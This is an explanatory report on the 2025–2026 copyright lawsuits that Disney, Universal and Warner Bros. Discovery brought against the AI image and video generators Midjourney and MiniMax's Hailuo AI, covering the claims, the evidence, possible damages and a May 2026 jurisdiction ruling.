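# Hollywood studios' lawsuits against AI image and video generators, including Midjourney and MiniMax

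## The studios, the AI companies and the copyright law at issue

Hollywood studios have filed three lawsuits in the federal district court in Los Angeles accusing two AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, of copyright infringement. The companies sell generators that produce pictures or short videos from a typed description, called a prompt. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American company, on 11 June 2025. Five Warner Bros. Discovery companies sued it on 4 September 2025, and Judge John Kronstadt consolidated the two suits on 4 November, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. All three studios sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the generator Hailuo AI, on 16 September 2025, and Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. has that case. The Midjourney case has reached discovery, the exchange of evidence. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate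 judge approved the terms on which Midjourney must hand over its training data, as PayAuthors reported in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the MiniMax suit on 22 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), and the studios and one of the defendants have since answered each other's claims. As of December 2026, neither case has gone to trial, and no judge has decided whether Midjourney or MiniMax infringed the studios' copyrights.

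### The parties

The plaintiffs are twelve companies from three groups. Disney sues through Disney Enterprises, Marvel Characters, MVL Film Finance, Lucasfilm and Twentieth Century Fox. Universal, which Comcast owns, sues through Universal City Studios Productions and the animation studio DreamWorks. The Warner Bros. Discovery plaintiffs are Warner Bros. Entertainment, DC Comics, The Cartoon Network, Turner Entertainment and Hanna-Barbera. The Disney and Universal companies brought the first suit, the Warner Bros. Discovery companies brought the second, and all twelve brought the third. The law firm Jenner & Block represents the plaintiffs in all three suits.

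The *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed against MiniMax lists the franchises each company owns. Disney has *Star Wars*, the Marvel superheroes, *The Simpsons*, Pixar's films and its own animation going back to *Snow White* in 1937. Warner Bros. Discovery has Superman, Batman and the rest of DC Comics, along with *Looney Tunes*, *Tom and Jerry*, *Scooby-Doo* and Cartoon Network series such as *Rick and Morty*. Universal has the Minions and, through DreamWorks, *Shrek* and *Kung Fu Panda*.

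The list describes characters in detail, down to the Minions' capsule shape and metal goggles, because the studios need copyright in the characters as well as in the films. They need both because someone who types "Darth Vader" into a generator typically gets him in a scene that no film contains. The studios say their registrations for the films and series cover the characters too. Midjourney disputes this, and told the court that many of the registrations expressly exclude material relating to the characters.

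Warner Bros. Discovery has been up for sale during its lawsuits. In December 2025 the law firm McKool Smith, which follows the Midjourney case, noted that Netflix intended to buy Warner Bros. for over $80 billion and that the effect on the lawsuit was unclear. Paramount later replaced Netflix as the buyer. Neither deal changes the plaintiffs, which are the subsidiaries that hold the copyrights. The docket lists Warner Bros. Discovery only as their corporate parent. A new owner could, however, make them more or less willing to settle.

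David Holz founded Midjourney in 2021. The company sells subscriptions, which reportedly brought in $300 million in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Studios Sue AI Image Generator Midjourney Over Copyright* (2025). Its service began with still images. After Disney and Universal sued, it added video, which lets subscribers animate images the service has made. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document the two sides had to file together in October 2025, Midjourney called itself a self-funded research lab with tens of millions of users, who had created more than a billion images. It has also made an insurance claim for the lawsuit, and its notice of interested parties names Holz and five insurers.

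MiniMax also dates from 2021 and runs both Hailuo AI and Talkie, a chatbot that competes in the US with Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). Bloomberg Law put its value at about $3 billion on the day of the suit, while the studios cited reports of $4 billion. The studios were not certain that a separate company called MiniMax exists. They named three defendants: MiniMax itself; Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT), which applied for the US trademark "MiniMax"; and Nanonoble of Singapore, which Apple's App Store lists as the developer of the Hailuo AI app and which receives the subscribers' payments. They pleaded in the alternative that MiniMax is only a subsidiary, division or trading name of SXJT. Only SXJT and Nanonoble have contested the suit. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the May ruling, *Disney Enterprises,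 Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), describes them as two defendants acting under the name MiniMax.

Hailuo AI makes images and six-second videos, and MiniMax advertised it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". At the time of the lawsuit, new users got 500 free credits, which were enough for 500 images or 20 videos and expired after three days. Paid plans cost $9.99 to $199.99 a month and let subscribers remove the MiniMax watermark. The website also has a public "Explore" page that shows videos made for subscribers, which matters for the rights described below.

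### How a diffusion model is trained and how it makes a picture

Midjourney's generators are diffusion models, a description repeated in the law blog post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). The name comes from physics, where diffusion is the spreading of a substance, such as ink in water, until no pattern remains. A diffusion model runs a similar process backwards, turning random noise into a picture.

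Training begins with a very large set of pictures, each with a caption. To assemble the set, the company has to copy the pictures onto storage that it controls. Holz told *Forbes* in 2022 that Midjourney had done "a big scrape of the internet", as PetaPixel recalled, and the company has told the court that its models needed billions of publicly available images. The training software then repeats one short exercise an enormous number of times:

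1. It takes a picture, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and mixes in random noise. Sometimes the result is slightly grainy, sometimes close to pure static.
2. The model, a very large formula with adjustable numerical settings, receives the spoiled picture together with its caption and computes an estimate of the noise.
3. The software made the noise itself, so it can measure how far off the estimate was. It then shifts each setting a little in the direction that would have reduced the error.

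The estimates improve over many rounds, but only if the settings come to reflect how captions relate to pictures. To separate noise from image in a very noisy picture captioned "Darth Vader", the model needs settings that in effect encode a black helmet and robe.

The finished model's settings don't change when it is used to make a new picture. The software starts from pure static. The model uses the user's prompt to estimate which part is noise, and the software removes some of that noise. Repeating these steps, usually a few dozen times, produces a picture. The same prompt gives a different picture if the starting static is different. Video models of this type process multiple frames together so that each frame fits its neighbours.

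The model does not look up a stored picture in this second process, but it can come very close to a picture that occurred many times in its training set, and closer still to a character that appeared in thousands of pictures, from every angle. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery allege that MiniMax selects which of their works "will be stored by and made available through Hailuo AI". By contrast, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney said in its August 2025 answer that its tool does not regurgitate training material and instead uses patterns and techniques learned from it, as any artist would.

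Copying may therefore occur both during training, when the company copies existing pictures to adjust the settings, and at output, when the service delivers a picture that may itself be a copy of a protected character. A court could find the copying for training lawful and still hold that an image of Darth Vader sold to a subscriber infringes.

The evidence also differs. Anyone with an account can test the output, and the studios' lawyers did so by typing prompts into Hailuo AI and putting the results in their complaint. Outsiders can't see the training, so the September 2026 order in the Midjourney case concerns the image and video datasets behind Midjourney's image models from version 4 to version 8 and its video model, with captions and any surviving "embedding vectors", the lists of numbers that represent a picture or a text inside such systems.

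### The rights at issue

Under section 106 of the US Copyright Act, only the copyright owner may copy a work, make new versions of it ("derivative works"), distribute copies to the public, or display it publicly. The owner of a film or video also has the exclusive right to perform it publicly, which includes showing it online. The studios say the generators violate all of these rights. Training involves copying. An output that shows Shrek in a new setting may be a copy, a new version or both. Delivering it as a download may count as distribution, and putting it on a page such as Hailuo AI's "Explore" may count as public display or, for a video, public performance.

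Direct infringement means doing one of these things oneself without permission. It doesn't require knowledge or intent, but a finding that the infringement was willful can increase the damages.

Secondary infringement means being liable for an infringement that someone else committed. It can be contributory, for instance when a party encourages others to infringe (inducement), or vicarious, when a party profits from infringement it had the power to stop. Both forms require that someone else directly infringed.

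Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The defendant has to prove it, and courts judge it by weighing the four factors in section 107 of the Act.

The studios plead direct infringement first and secondary infringement as a fallback. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the studios in the first Midjourney suit included the fallback in case Midjourney argued that its subscribers were the direct infringers. Midjourney has since made that argument, saying in the joint report that its users, not the company, prompt the tool. It defends its training as fair use.

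### The stages of a US civil case

A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and says which laws the defendant broke. These claims are untested at that stage, including Disney and Universal's (2025) description of Midjourney as "a bottomless pit of plagiarism". The plaintiff must also formally deliver the complaint to each defendant, which can take months when the defendant is abroad. The studios suing MiniMax were using the Hague Convention, a treaty on sending court papers across borders. More than 90 days passed without proof of delivery, and Judge Blumenfeld ordered the studios to explain by 29 December 2025 why he should not dismiss the suit for that reason, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright litigation.

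The defendant may then file a motion to dismiss. For most purposes, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. A defendant can also argue, as SXJT and Nanonoble did, that the court lacks jurisdiction over it. Winning the motion may end the case, although judges often let the plaintiff revise the complaint. A defendant that loses the motion has lost little more than the chance to end the case early. The MiniMax ruling of May 2026 decided a motion of this kind and did not find that Hailuo AI infringes.

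The defendant then files an answer, in which it admits or denies each allegation and raises its defences. Midjourney answered Disney and Universal in August 2025 and the Warner Bros. Discovery companies on 7 October. An answer can also include claims against the plaintiff, as Nanonoble's did. Nanonoble argued that the studios' lawyers and investigators had accepted Hailuo AI's terms of use when they signed in to generate their examples, and that those terms require the studios to cover any damages Nanonoble has to pay them, according to MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shieled from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied in June 2026 by challenging the terms themselves, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use* (2026).

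After filing an answer, a defendant can still move for judgment on the pleadings, which works much like a motion to dismiss. Midjourney did so in July 2026, but only on the contributory infringement claim, and the motion was still pending in October. Even if it succeeds, the studios' direct infringement claims will remain.

In discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents and data, and witnesses testify under oath. A judge, often a magistrate judge, resolves disputes over what each side must produce. These rulings do not decide who is right, but they can affect the outcome because the studios can hardly prove what is in a training set they have never seen.

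After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment. The judge grants it where the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter, and it can decide a single claim or defence, or the whole case. This is probably the earliest stage at which the court could rule on fair use in the studios' case against Midjourney. In October 2025 the studios proposed 21 December 2026 as the deadline for filing motions, and Midjourney proposed 29 March 2027.

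Any claims that remain go to trial. The studios have asked for a jury in the MiniMax case, and Midjourney asked for one in its answer to the Warner Bros. Discovery companies' complaint. A jury would decide disputed facts, such as whether an output copies a character and whether the infringement was willful, and the judge would decide whether to order a company to stop infringing. The loser can appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

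The parties can also settle at any stage. Kronstadt sent the studios and Midjourney to private mediation with a deadline of 19 August 2026, and they chose Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge of the same court, as mediator, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Six weeks after that deadline, they were still litigating over the training data.

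## What each lawsuit claims and what the studios ask for

In all three complaints, the studios allege that the AI company copied their films and series to train its generator, that the generator makes copies of their characters for paying subscribers, and that the company knows this and could stop it. They sue for direct infringement, both in training and in the generator's output, and for secondary infringement as a fallback. The studios also complain that the companies falsely imply the studios' endorsement. Such complaints normally fall under trademark law, but the studios sue only under copyright law.

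### The evidence in each complaint

In their June 2025 suit, Disney and Universal show what Midjourney returned for 31 short prompts, with each result beside an official image of the character. Most of the prompts ask for a character outright, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" or "Homer Simpson, animated", but a few don't. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" produced Sulley, the blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.* The studios add eight prompts from the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who tested Midjourney for a January 2024 article in *IEEE Spectrum* and avoided naming characters. "Yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" produced Minions, and "screencap" alone produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa. It is harder for Midjourney to blame the user for an image of Elsa when the prompt was only "screencap".

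The same law firm used this method again in Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), with 21 examples ranging from "Bugs Bunny, Looney Tunes cartoon character" to "Batman, screencap from The Dark Knight". Here too, a prompt that named no characters, "classic comic book superhero battle", produced Superman, Batman and the Flash.

The third complaint is Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery's *Disney v. Minimax* (2025). The studios say that a Hailuo AI subscriber can download high-quality images and videos of Darth Vader, Wonder Woman or the Minions after a simple request, and that those of Darth Vader carry Hailuo branding. The complaint includes dozens of screenshots of such outputs, according to Engadget's *Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Universal file joint lawsuit*. The lawsuit was the first of its kind in the US against a Chinese AI company, according to PetaPixel's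 *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator* (2025).

Each complaint comes with lists of works that the studios call representative and not exhaustive. Warner Bros. Discovery's list against Midjourney is 14 pages long, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warner Bros. Discovery sues Midjourney AI platform provider for massive copyright infringement*.

| | Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | Warner Bros. Discovery v. Midjourney | Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery v. MiniMax |
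|---|---|---|---|
| Case number and date | 2:25-cv-05275, 11 June 2025 | 2:25-cv-08376, 4 September 2025 | 2:25-cv-08768, 16 September 2025 |
| Plaintiffs | Five Disney and two Universal companies | Five Warner Bros. Discovery companies | All twelve |
| Works listed | 199 films, episodes and other works | A 14-page list | Three lists, one per studio group |
| Characters include | Darth Vader, Iron Man, the Simpsons, Elsa, Shrek, the Minions | Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny, Scooby-Doo, Rick and Morty | Darth Vader, Spider-Man, Superman, the Joker, Shrek, the Minions |
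| Sample request | "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | "Bugs Bunny, Looney Tunes cartoon character" | Darth Vader in a particular setting |
| Alleged copying in training | Midjourney downloaded, reformatted and trained on the works, again for each major version | Midjourney developed its service with "illegal copies" | MiniMax developed Hailuo AI with "innumerable unauthorized copies" |
| Alleged warning or sign of knowledge | Letters of 4 November 2024 and 30 May 2025 | Midjourney blocked many videos of the characters, then lifted the block | An earlier request to stop |
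| Rights at issue | Copying, new versions, distribution, public display | The same, plus public performance | The same, plus public performance |
| Claims | Direct infringement; secondary infringement as a fallback | Direct and secondary infringement | Direct and secondary infringement |

The first suit, by Disney and Universal, does not include a public performance claim because Midjourney had no video service yet. The studios could only predict that Midjourney would launch one and that it would copy their characters. Midjourney launched the service on about 18 June 2025, a week after they sued. By September, Warner Bros. Discovery could include frames from finished videos in its complaint. Each video ran for five seconds, and a subscriber could extend it four times, by up to four seconds each time.

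### What the studios say about training

Disney and Universal describe Midjourney's training as three steps, each of which makes copies. Midjourney first downloaded pictures and videos with scrapers and similar tools. It then filtered the collection and converted what remained to a common format, making a new copy of each item. Finally, it trained the model. The studios say Midjourney repeated these steps for each major version, and they cite a remark by its founder, David Holz, that version 6 was the third model the company had trained from scratch.

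The studios also claim that the finished model itself contains copies of their works. They argue that the Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which a work can be reproduced with the aid of a machine, and that Midjourney's model reproduces Yoda whenever a subscriber asks. If a court agreed, the studios could object to Midjourney keeping and using the model, as well as to how the company made it.

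Much of this is inference, which the studios plead "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it. They can also point to Holz's own statements. He told an interviewer in 2022 that Midjourney "grabs everything they can", and when *Forbes* asked that year whether the company had sought consent from artists whose work was still under copyright, he said no, explaining that there was no registry for tracing a hundred million images to their owners. Holz thus came close to admitting that Midjourney copied protected pictures, but his statements don't show which ones. The studios rely on the outputs to show that, since a model that draws Sulley in detail has presumably trained on pictures of Sulley.

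### Warnings and safeguards

Disney's lawyers wrote to Holz on 4 November 2024, seven months before the suit. Midjourney replied on 11 December that it was reviewing the letter and, according to Disney, never wrote again. Universal's lawyers sent their letter on 30 May 2025, twelve days before suing, and got no answer. Both studios asked Midjourney to stop using their works without a licence, to describe any safeguards it had, and to identify the works it had trained on or, failing that, all its sources. Between the two letters, Midjourney released version 7 of its image generator.

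The studios need their letters to Midjourney to show that the infringement was willful. Disney's letter is stronger evidence of this than Universal's, which gave Midjourney only twelve days, hardly enough time to build a filter. The studios say they also asked MiniMax to stop and that it continued.

In all three complaints, the studios also base an argument on the filters the companies already had. When Disney and Universal submitted a prompt of a kind Midjourney forbids, they got a message that its "AI Moderator" was unsure about the request. Midjourney's rules barred nudity, real-world violence, hate speech and misleading images of public figures, among other things, but the studios say it did nothing comparable for copyrighted characters. They say MiniMax also filtered violence and nudity but did nothing comparable for copyrighted characters.

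This shows that the companies could control what their generators produced, but not that filtering characters would be as easy. A nudity filter has to recognise one broad category, while a character filter has to recognise thousands of characters and distinguish Superman from any other man in a blue suit and red cape. The studios answer that competing services already filter characters.

Warner Bros. Discovery has stronger evidence on this point. When Midjourney launched video, it refused to animate many of its own images of Warner Bros. Discovery's characters. In August 2025 it dropped the restriction and announced an improvement in "video moderation" that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". Warner Bros. Discovery argues that Midjourney could have blocked those images only because it recognised that they infringed. Midjourney may instead have been cautious because Disney and Universal had sued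 it a week before the launch. Either way, Midjourney had a working filter for at least some of the characters and chose to remove it while a copyright suit was pending.

Disney and Universal name two safeguards in their complaint: rejecting prompts that ask for their characters and screening finished images. Warner Bros. Discovery asks for a third, leaving its works out of the training data.

### Advertisements and public galleries

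Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery allege that MiniMax used their characters in its own advertising. They cite an image of the Joker on Hailuo AI's official Instagram account, an advertisement with videos of Groot, Rocket Raccoon, Spider-Man and Supergirl, and a Minion on MiniMax's official WeChat page. If the allegations are true, MiniMax itself, rather than a subscriber, chose and published this material, which is a familiar kind of direct infringement. The studios say MiniMax also encouraged subscribers to infringe. The WeChat example is probably the weakest, because most WeChat users are in China and the suit is about US copyrights.

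The slogan "Hollywood studio in your pocket" is weaker evidence on its own, because it could also describe a tool for making original films. The studios use it mainly to argue that MiniMax set out to compete with Los Angeles companies, which also helps them justify suing there.

Midjourney's equivalent is its "Explore" page, a public, searchable gallery of pictures it has made for subscribers. Disney and Universal ran 32 searches on it, for names such as "Iron Man", "Baby Yoda" and "Shrek", and report that each brought up images of the character. The page also displayed the prompts behind the pictures, so visitors could copy them. Disney and Universal say Midjourney curates the results and therefore knows what they contain. But they plead the curation on information and belief, and an automatic search could return the same pictures without anyone at Midjourney choosing them. Warner Bros.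 Discovery also cites Midjourney TV, a round-the-clock stream of videos made for subscribers, which launched in late July 2025 on Midjourney's site and YouTube.

The gallery helps the studios because Midjourney runs the page, so it can't easily say that its users are the ones displaying the pictures. The pictures also show that real subscribers, not just the studios' lawyers, were asking for these characters. Disney and Universal quote Reddit posts for the same purpose, including one by a user who shared a picture of Yoda and gave the prompt as "yoda".

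### Why the studios put outputs first

In most earlier copyright suits against AI companies, the plaintiffs discussed training first. Many were writers and artists, and the part they could describe most easily was the copying of their work for training data. Disney and Universal instead spend 31 paragraphs on prompts and outputs, then five on training.

The studios own famous characters that are recognisable in a single picture, so one generated image can make the copying obvious. A novelist's copyright mainly protects the wording of a book, so a chatbot has to repeat a good deal of text before the copying is as clear.

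Leading with outputs helps the studios in several ways. They could gather their evidence before they sued, and a jury can compare two pictures of Bart Simpson without learning how a diffusion model works. The outputs are also evidence of what the model was trained on. Finally, outputs are harder to defend as fair use than training is. A company can argue that training used a film for a new purpose, teaching a model how pictures relate to words, but that argument doesn't fit a picture of Yoda given to someone who wanted one.

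The choice has costs too:

- Midjourney can blame its users for the outputs but not for the training, in which they take no part.
- The studios' lawyers ordered many of the sample pictures themselves. Midjourney can argue that these show what its service is able to do and not how subscribers use it.
- The studios have to prove their case character by character: that they own the character, that copyright protects it, and that the output resembles it closely enough.
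- A company can change its outputs quickly. If Midjourney added good filters tomorrow, the studios could still claim for past infringement, but they would have less need of a court order.

If the studios won only on outputs, Midjourney might be able to keep its models and continue training new ones on films, as long as subscribers never received a recognisable character. This is presumably why the studios also challenge the training, though more briefly. In the MiniMax case, the claims about outputs and training both survived the motion to dismiss, as Loeb & Loeb noted.

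### Damages

The Copyright Act lets a successful plaintiff choose between two ways of calculating the monetary award at any time before the final judgment.

The first is the plaintiff's actual losses plus any of the infringer's profits that those losses don't already reflect. The losses could include licence fees. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney undercuts companies that pay to use their characters. To claim profits, the studios would have to prove Midjourney's revenue, and Midjourney would then have to prove its costs and how much of the money came from something other than infringement. Midjourney charges $10 to $120 a month for its whole service, with no separate charge for images of the studios' characters, so the two sides could dispute how much of the money came from infringement.

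The second measure, statutory damages, avoids that argument. The court awards $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Disney and Universal ask for the maximum. Warner Bros. Discovery does too in its own suit, according to TV Technology's *Warner Bros. Discovery Sues Midjourney*. PetaPixel reported the same demand against MiniMax.

The lists attached to the first complaint show what this could come to. Disney lists 163 works and Universal 37, which makes 200, but Disney lists one episode of *The Book of Boba Fett* twice. That leaves 199:

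- Lowest award: 199 × $750 = $149,250
- Highest award without willfulness: 199 × $30,000 = $5.97 million
- Highest award with willfulness: 199 × $150,000 = $29.85 million

The number of pictures does not affect this calculation, because the Act provides one award per work for all the infringements in the case. The maximum would come to $29,850 a picture if Midjourney had made 1,000 infringing pictures, and about $3 a picture if it had made ten million. For the same reason, the studios would not collect twice for a film that Midjourney copied both in training and in its outputs. A win on outputs alone could therefore bring in as much as a win on both, at least for the works whose characters appear in the outputs.

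Each added work raises the maximum damages by $150,000. *The Simpsons* already accounts for 47 of Disney's listed works, worth up to $7.05 million, and Disney could add hundreds of other episodes.

Midjourney could argue that the maximum damages should be lower. Twelve of the entries name Darth Vader. The maximum for those entries would be $1.8 million if a court found that a picture of him infringed all twelve works, but $150,000 if it found that the picture copied only the 1977 film in which he first appeared. The lists also include separate entries for the DVD release of *Despicable Me* and the Mandarin version of *Kung Fu Panda 3*. Under the Act, all the parts of a compilation or derivative work count as one work, and Midjourney could argue that each of these should be counted together with the original film.

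Even the full $29.85 million would be about 36 days of Midjourney's reported 2024 revenue of $300 million. The Warner Bros. Discovery works would add to that sum, and the studios also ask for their legal fees. Midjourney could probably still pay and stay in business, unless the studios added many more works or chose to claim its profits and proved that those were large.

### The injunction

An injunction could cost Midjourney more than the damages, because it would apply to every picture the company makes afterward. Disney and Universal ask the judge to bar Midjourney from copying, displaying or distributing their works, and from offering its image service or its then-unreleased video service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". The studios want a similar order against Hailuo AI, according to Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright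 Infringement* (2025).

Such an order would let Midjourney stay in business with filters. Disney and Universal do not specifically ask the court to make Midjourney destroy its existing models, though they leave room for any further relief the judge thinks proper. The ban on copying could still restrict Midjourney, which would have to license the studios' works or keep them out of the training data for its next model.

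The judge would have trouble applying the word "appropriate". Blocking a list of names would stop "Darth Vader" but not "black armor with light sword", the prompt Marcus and Southen used to generate an image of him. Midjourney would probably have to check the finished pictures as well, and the judge would have to decide how many failures to tolerate.

To get an injunction, the studios would have to prove infringement and show harm that money can't repair. The judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. To prepare for this, Disney and Universal say Midjourney takes away their control over who may use their characters and on what terms. Midjourney could reply that the studios regularly license their characters for money, so money would be an adequate remedy.

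The studios have another reason to seek an injunction against MiniMax, since a US judgment for damages may be hard to collect in China. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery say that Hailuo AI reaches Americans through Apple's and Google's app stores and takes their payments through Stripe. An injunction would give Apple, Google and Stripe, as American companies, a strong reason to stop dealing with the service, even if MiniMax ignored the court.

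## The May 2026 ruling that let the MiniMax case proceed

On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld ruled that the studios' claims against two MiniMax companies, SXJT of Shanghai and Nanonoble of Singapore, could go forward. He also ruled that the studios had shown enough, for now, to keep SXJT in his Los Angeles court. It had taken the studios eight months to bring the companies before the court, which they had to do before they could ask for an injunction or damages.

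### Delivering the complaint abroad

A plaintiff in a US federal court normally has 90 days to serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the complaint and a summons. The studios' time would have run out on 15 December 2025. Blumenfeld ordered them to explain the delay on 19 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025), but the order did not appear on the public docket until 23 December, six days before his deadline for a response. If the studios did not answer, he would treat that as consent to dismissal. The summons that the clerk had issued on 27 October was still outstanding, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld orders Disney to show cause* (2025) noted.

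The studios replied on 24 December that the 90-day limit does not apply to defendants in China and Singapore. *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (Levy, 2025) reported that they had hired specialists in both countries, who told them service could take eight to 24 months. The studios had the stronger argument, because Rule 4(m) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which sets the limit, exempts service in a foreign country. Judges still expect a plaintiff to show that it is trying to serve the defendant.

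Service under the Hague Convention is slow because it goes through governments. The plaintiff sends translated papers to the foreign state's designated office, which arranges delivery. China objects to service by post, so the studios could not send the papers to Shanghai by courier. Blumenfeld let the case continue and set a status conference for 8 May 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

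SXJT and Nanonoble appeared before then. By 10 April, less than four months after the studios gave their estimate, they had asked the judge to dismiss the suit. A defendant that files such a motion without objecting to service cannot raise that objection later. The motions challenged the court's jurisdiction and the studios' claims, so service is probably no longer in dispute.

### The motions to dismiss

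The Chinese side argued that the court lacked jurisdiction over it, while Nanonoble argued that the studios had no valid claim, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World credited both motions to Nanonoble, but MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) names SXJT as the company whose jurisdictional challenge Blumenfeld rejected. Who filed which motion matters because a company that moves to dismiss without contesting jurisdiction normally gives up the right to contest it later, so SXJT can still raise the point but Nanonoble probably can't.

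The fullest account of the arguments is AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), which draws on summaries by law firms and blogs and is less reliable than the filings themselves. It attributes two arguments to the Chinese side: that MiniMax is a brand name and not a legal entity, so no court can have jurisdiction over it, and that any dealings with the United States were Nanonoble's and not SXJT's. It attributes four to Nanonoble:

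- The studios had registered films and series, and had not shown that they registered the characters.
- The training took place in China, outside the reach of US copyright law.
- The studios had themselves ordered the 52 videos they complained of, and an owner can't infringe its own copyright.
- Nanonoble had not encouraged its users to infringe.

The defendants called it "ironic" that a case about artificial intelligence was itself "entirely artificial", according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*. MLex's *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026) reported on 1 May that the studios had replied that MiniMax was trying to "wish away" the claims, and that it was hard to imagine a better-supported copyright complaint. Blumenfeld ruled a week before the hearing date of 29 May given by AI Law Wiki.

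The brand-name argument would not have helped SXJT much even if it had succeeded. If MiniMax is only a name, a company using that name did whatever was done under it, and SXJT is the company that applied to register it as a US trademark. Blumenfeld described SXJT as the company "of which MiniMax is a division or subsidiary", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*. That wording follows the studios' allegations and leaves open whether MiniMax exists as a separate company. The studios also sued "Does 1 through 20", placeholders for defendants they can't yet name. If discovery shows that another company trained the models, the studios could try to add it as a defendant.

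### The court's power over a Shanghai company

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular defendant. A US state's courts can have it over a company on two main grounds. The first is that the company is at home in the state, usually because it is incorporated or headquartered there, in which case anyone can sue it there over anything. The second is that the lawsuit arises from the company's own dealings with the state.

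SXJT is at home in Shanghai. The second ground is awkward for online businesses because a foreign company can have customers in all fifty states without aiming at any one of them. In 1987 the Supreme Court suggested closing this gap, and the result was Rule 4(k)(2), which lets a federal court add up a foreign company's dealings with the whole country. The Ninth Circuit's *Lang Van, Inc. v. VNG Corporation*, a 2022 decision that binds the Los Angeles court, sets out three requirements:

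1. The claim arises under federal law. Copyright claims do.
2. No state's courts could hear the case against the defendant. The plaintiff doesn't have to rule out fifty states one by one. If the defendant denies that the state where it was sued has jurisdiction and won't name another that does, the court can treat this requirement as met. SXJT's own objection therefore helped the studios here.
3. Jurisdiction is consistent with due process. The defendant must have deliberately directed its activities at the United States, the claim must arise from or relate to those activities, and it must be reasonable to make the defendant answer there. Once the plaintiff has made its case on the first two requirements, the defendant has to show that jurisdiction would be unreasonable.

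The studios met the third requirement with SXJT's trademark application for MINIMAX at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Loeb & Loeb report that Blumenfeld found this enough for a prima facie showing of jurisdiction, which suffices unless the other side later disproves it. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a short digest of the order, also attributes the filings to SXJT and says they established sufficient contacts with the United States.

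SXJT's trademark application was hard to reconcile with its argument that the American business was Nanonoble's alone. US trademark rights depend on doing business under the name, so an applicant must declare that it already uses the name in US commerce or genuinely intends to. SXJT had therefore told a federal agency that it was selling, or meant to sell, under the MiniMax name in the United States.

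Another court reasoned similarly about Polygroup Macau, a company with more than 60 US trademarks. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Flanagan, Chediak and colleagues, 2026) explains that Polygroup gained legal advantages and took on continuing duties in the United States by registering and maintaining the marks. It also let sister companies sell products under those marks, much as the studios say Nanonoble sells Hailuo AI for MiniMax. But Polygroup's ties were stronger, because it had dozens of registrations, while Loeb & Loeb mention only an application by SXJT. A company may apply mainly to stop someone else from taking its name.

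*Disney, Universal And Warner Bros Defeat MiniMax’s Bid* (Negi, 2026), a brief secondhand account, reported that Blumenfeld also relied on evidence that MiniMax offered the Hailuo app in the United States. The two sides disagreed about the facts, and Blumenfeld wrote that the "competing evidence" had to be resolved in the studios' favour at this stage.

### How *Lang Van* compares

Lang Van, a California company that owns the copyright in more than 12,000 Vietnamese songs, sued the Vietnamese company VNG in 2014 over Zing MP3, a music website and app. The trial judge dismissed the suit twice for lack of jurisdiction, and the Ninth Circuit reversed him twice, the second time in July 2022. The parties thus spent eight years on a question that Blumenfeld answered, provisionally, in six weeks. The contacts in the two cases overlap, though those on the MiniMax side are still largely allegations:

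| | VNG's Zing MP3 | Hailuo AI |
|---|---|---|
| US app stores | VNG put the app in Apple's store in 2011 and Google's in 2012; US users downloaded it more than 320,000 times | Both stores carry the app, and Apple's lists Nanonoble as the developer |
| US trademark | VNG obtained one for its music services | SXJT applied for MINIMAX |
| US revenue | VNG said it had none before 22 January 2014 | US subscribers pay through Stripe, and Nanonoble receives the money |
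| Source of the disputed material | VNG's employees uploaded the songs | The generator makes each picture or video after a user's prompt |

VNG argued that its market was Vietnam, and by its figures the United States accounted for only 1.15% of sessions on the website and 4.04% on the iPhone app. The Ninth Circuit judges were unpersuaded, because VNG had chosen to release an English version in the United States and could evidently block American users when it wanted to. It had blocked them from some major labels' music but not from Lang Van's songs.

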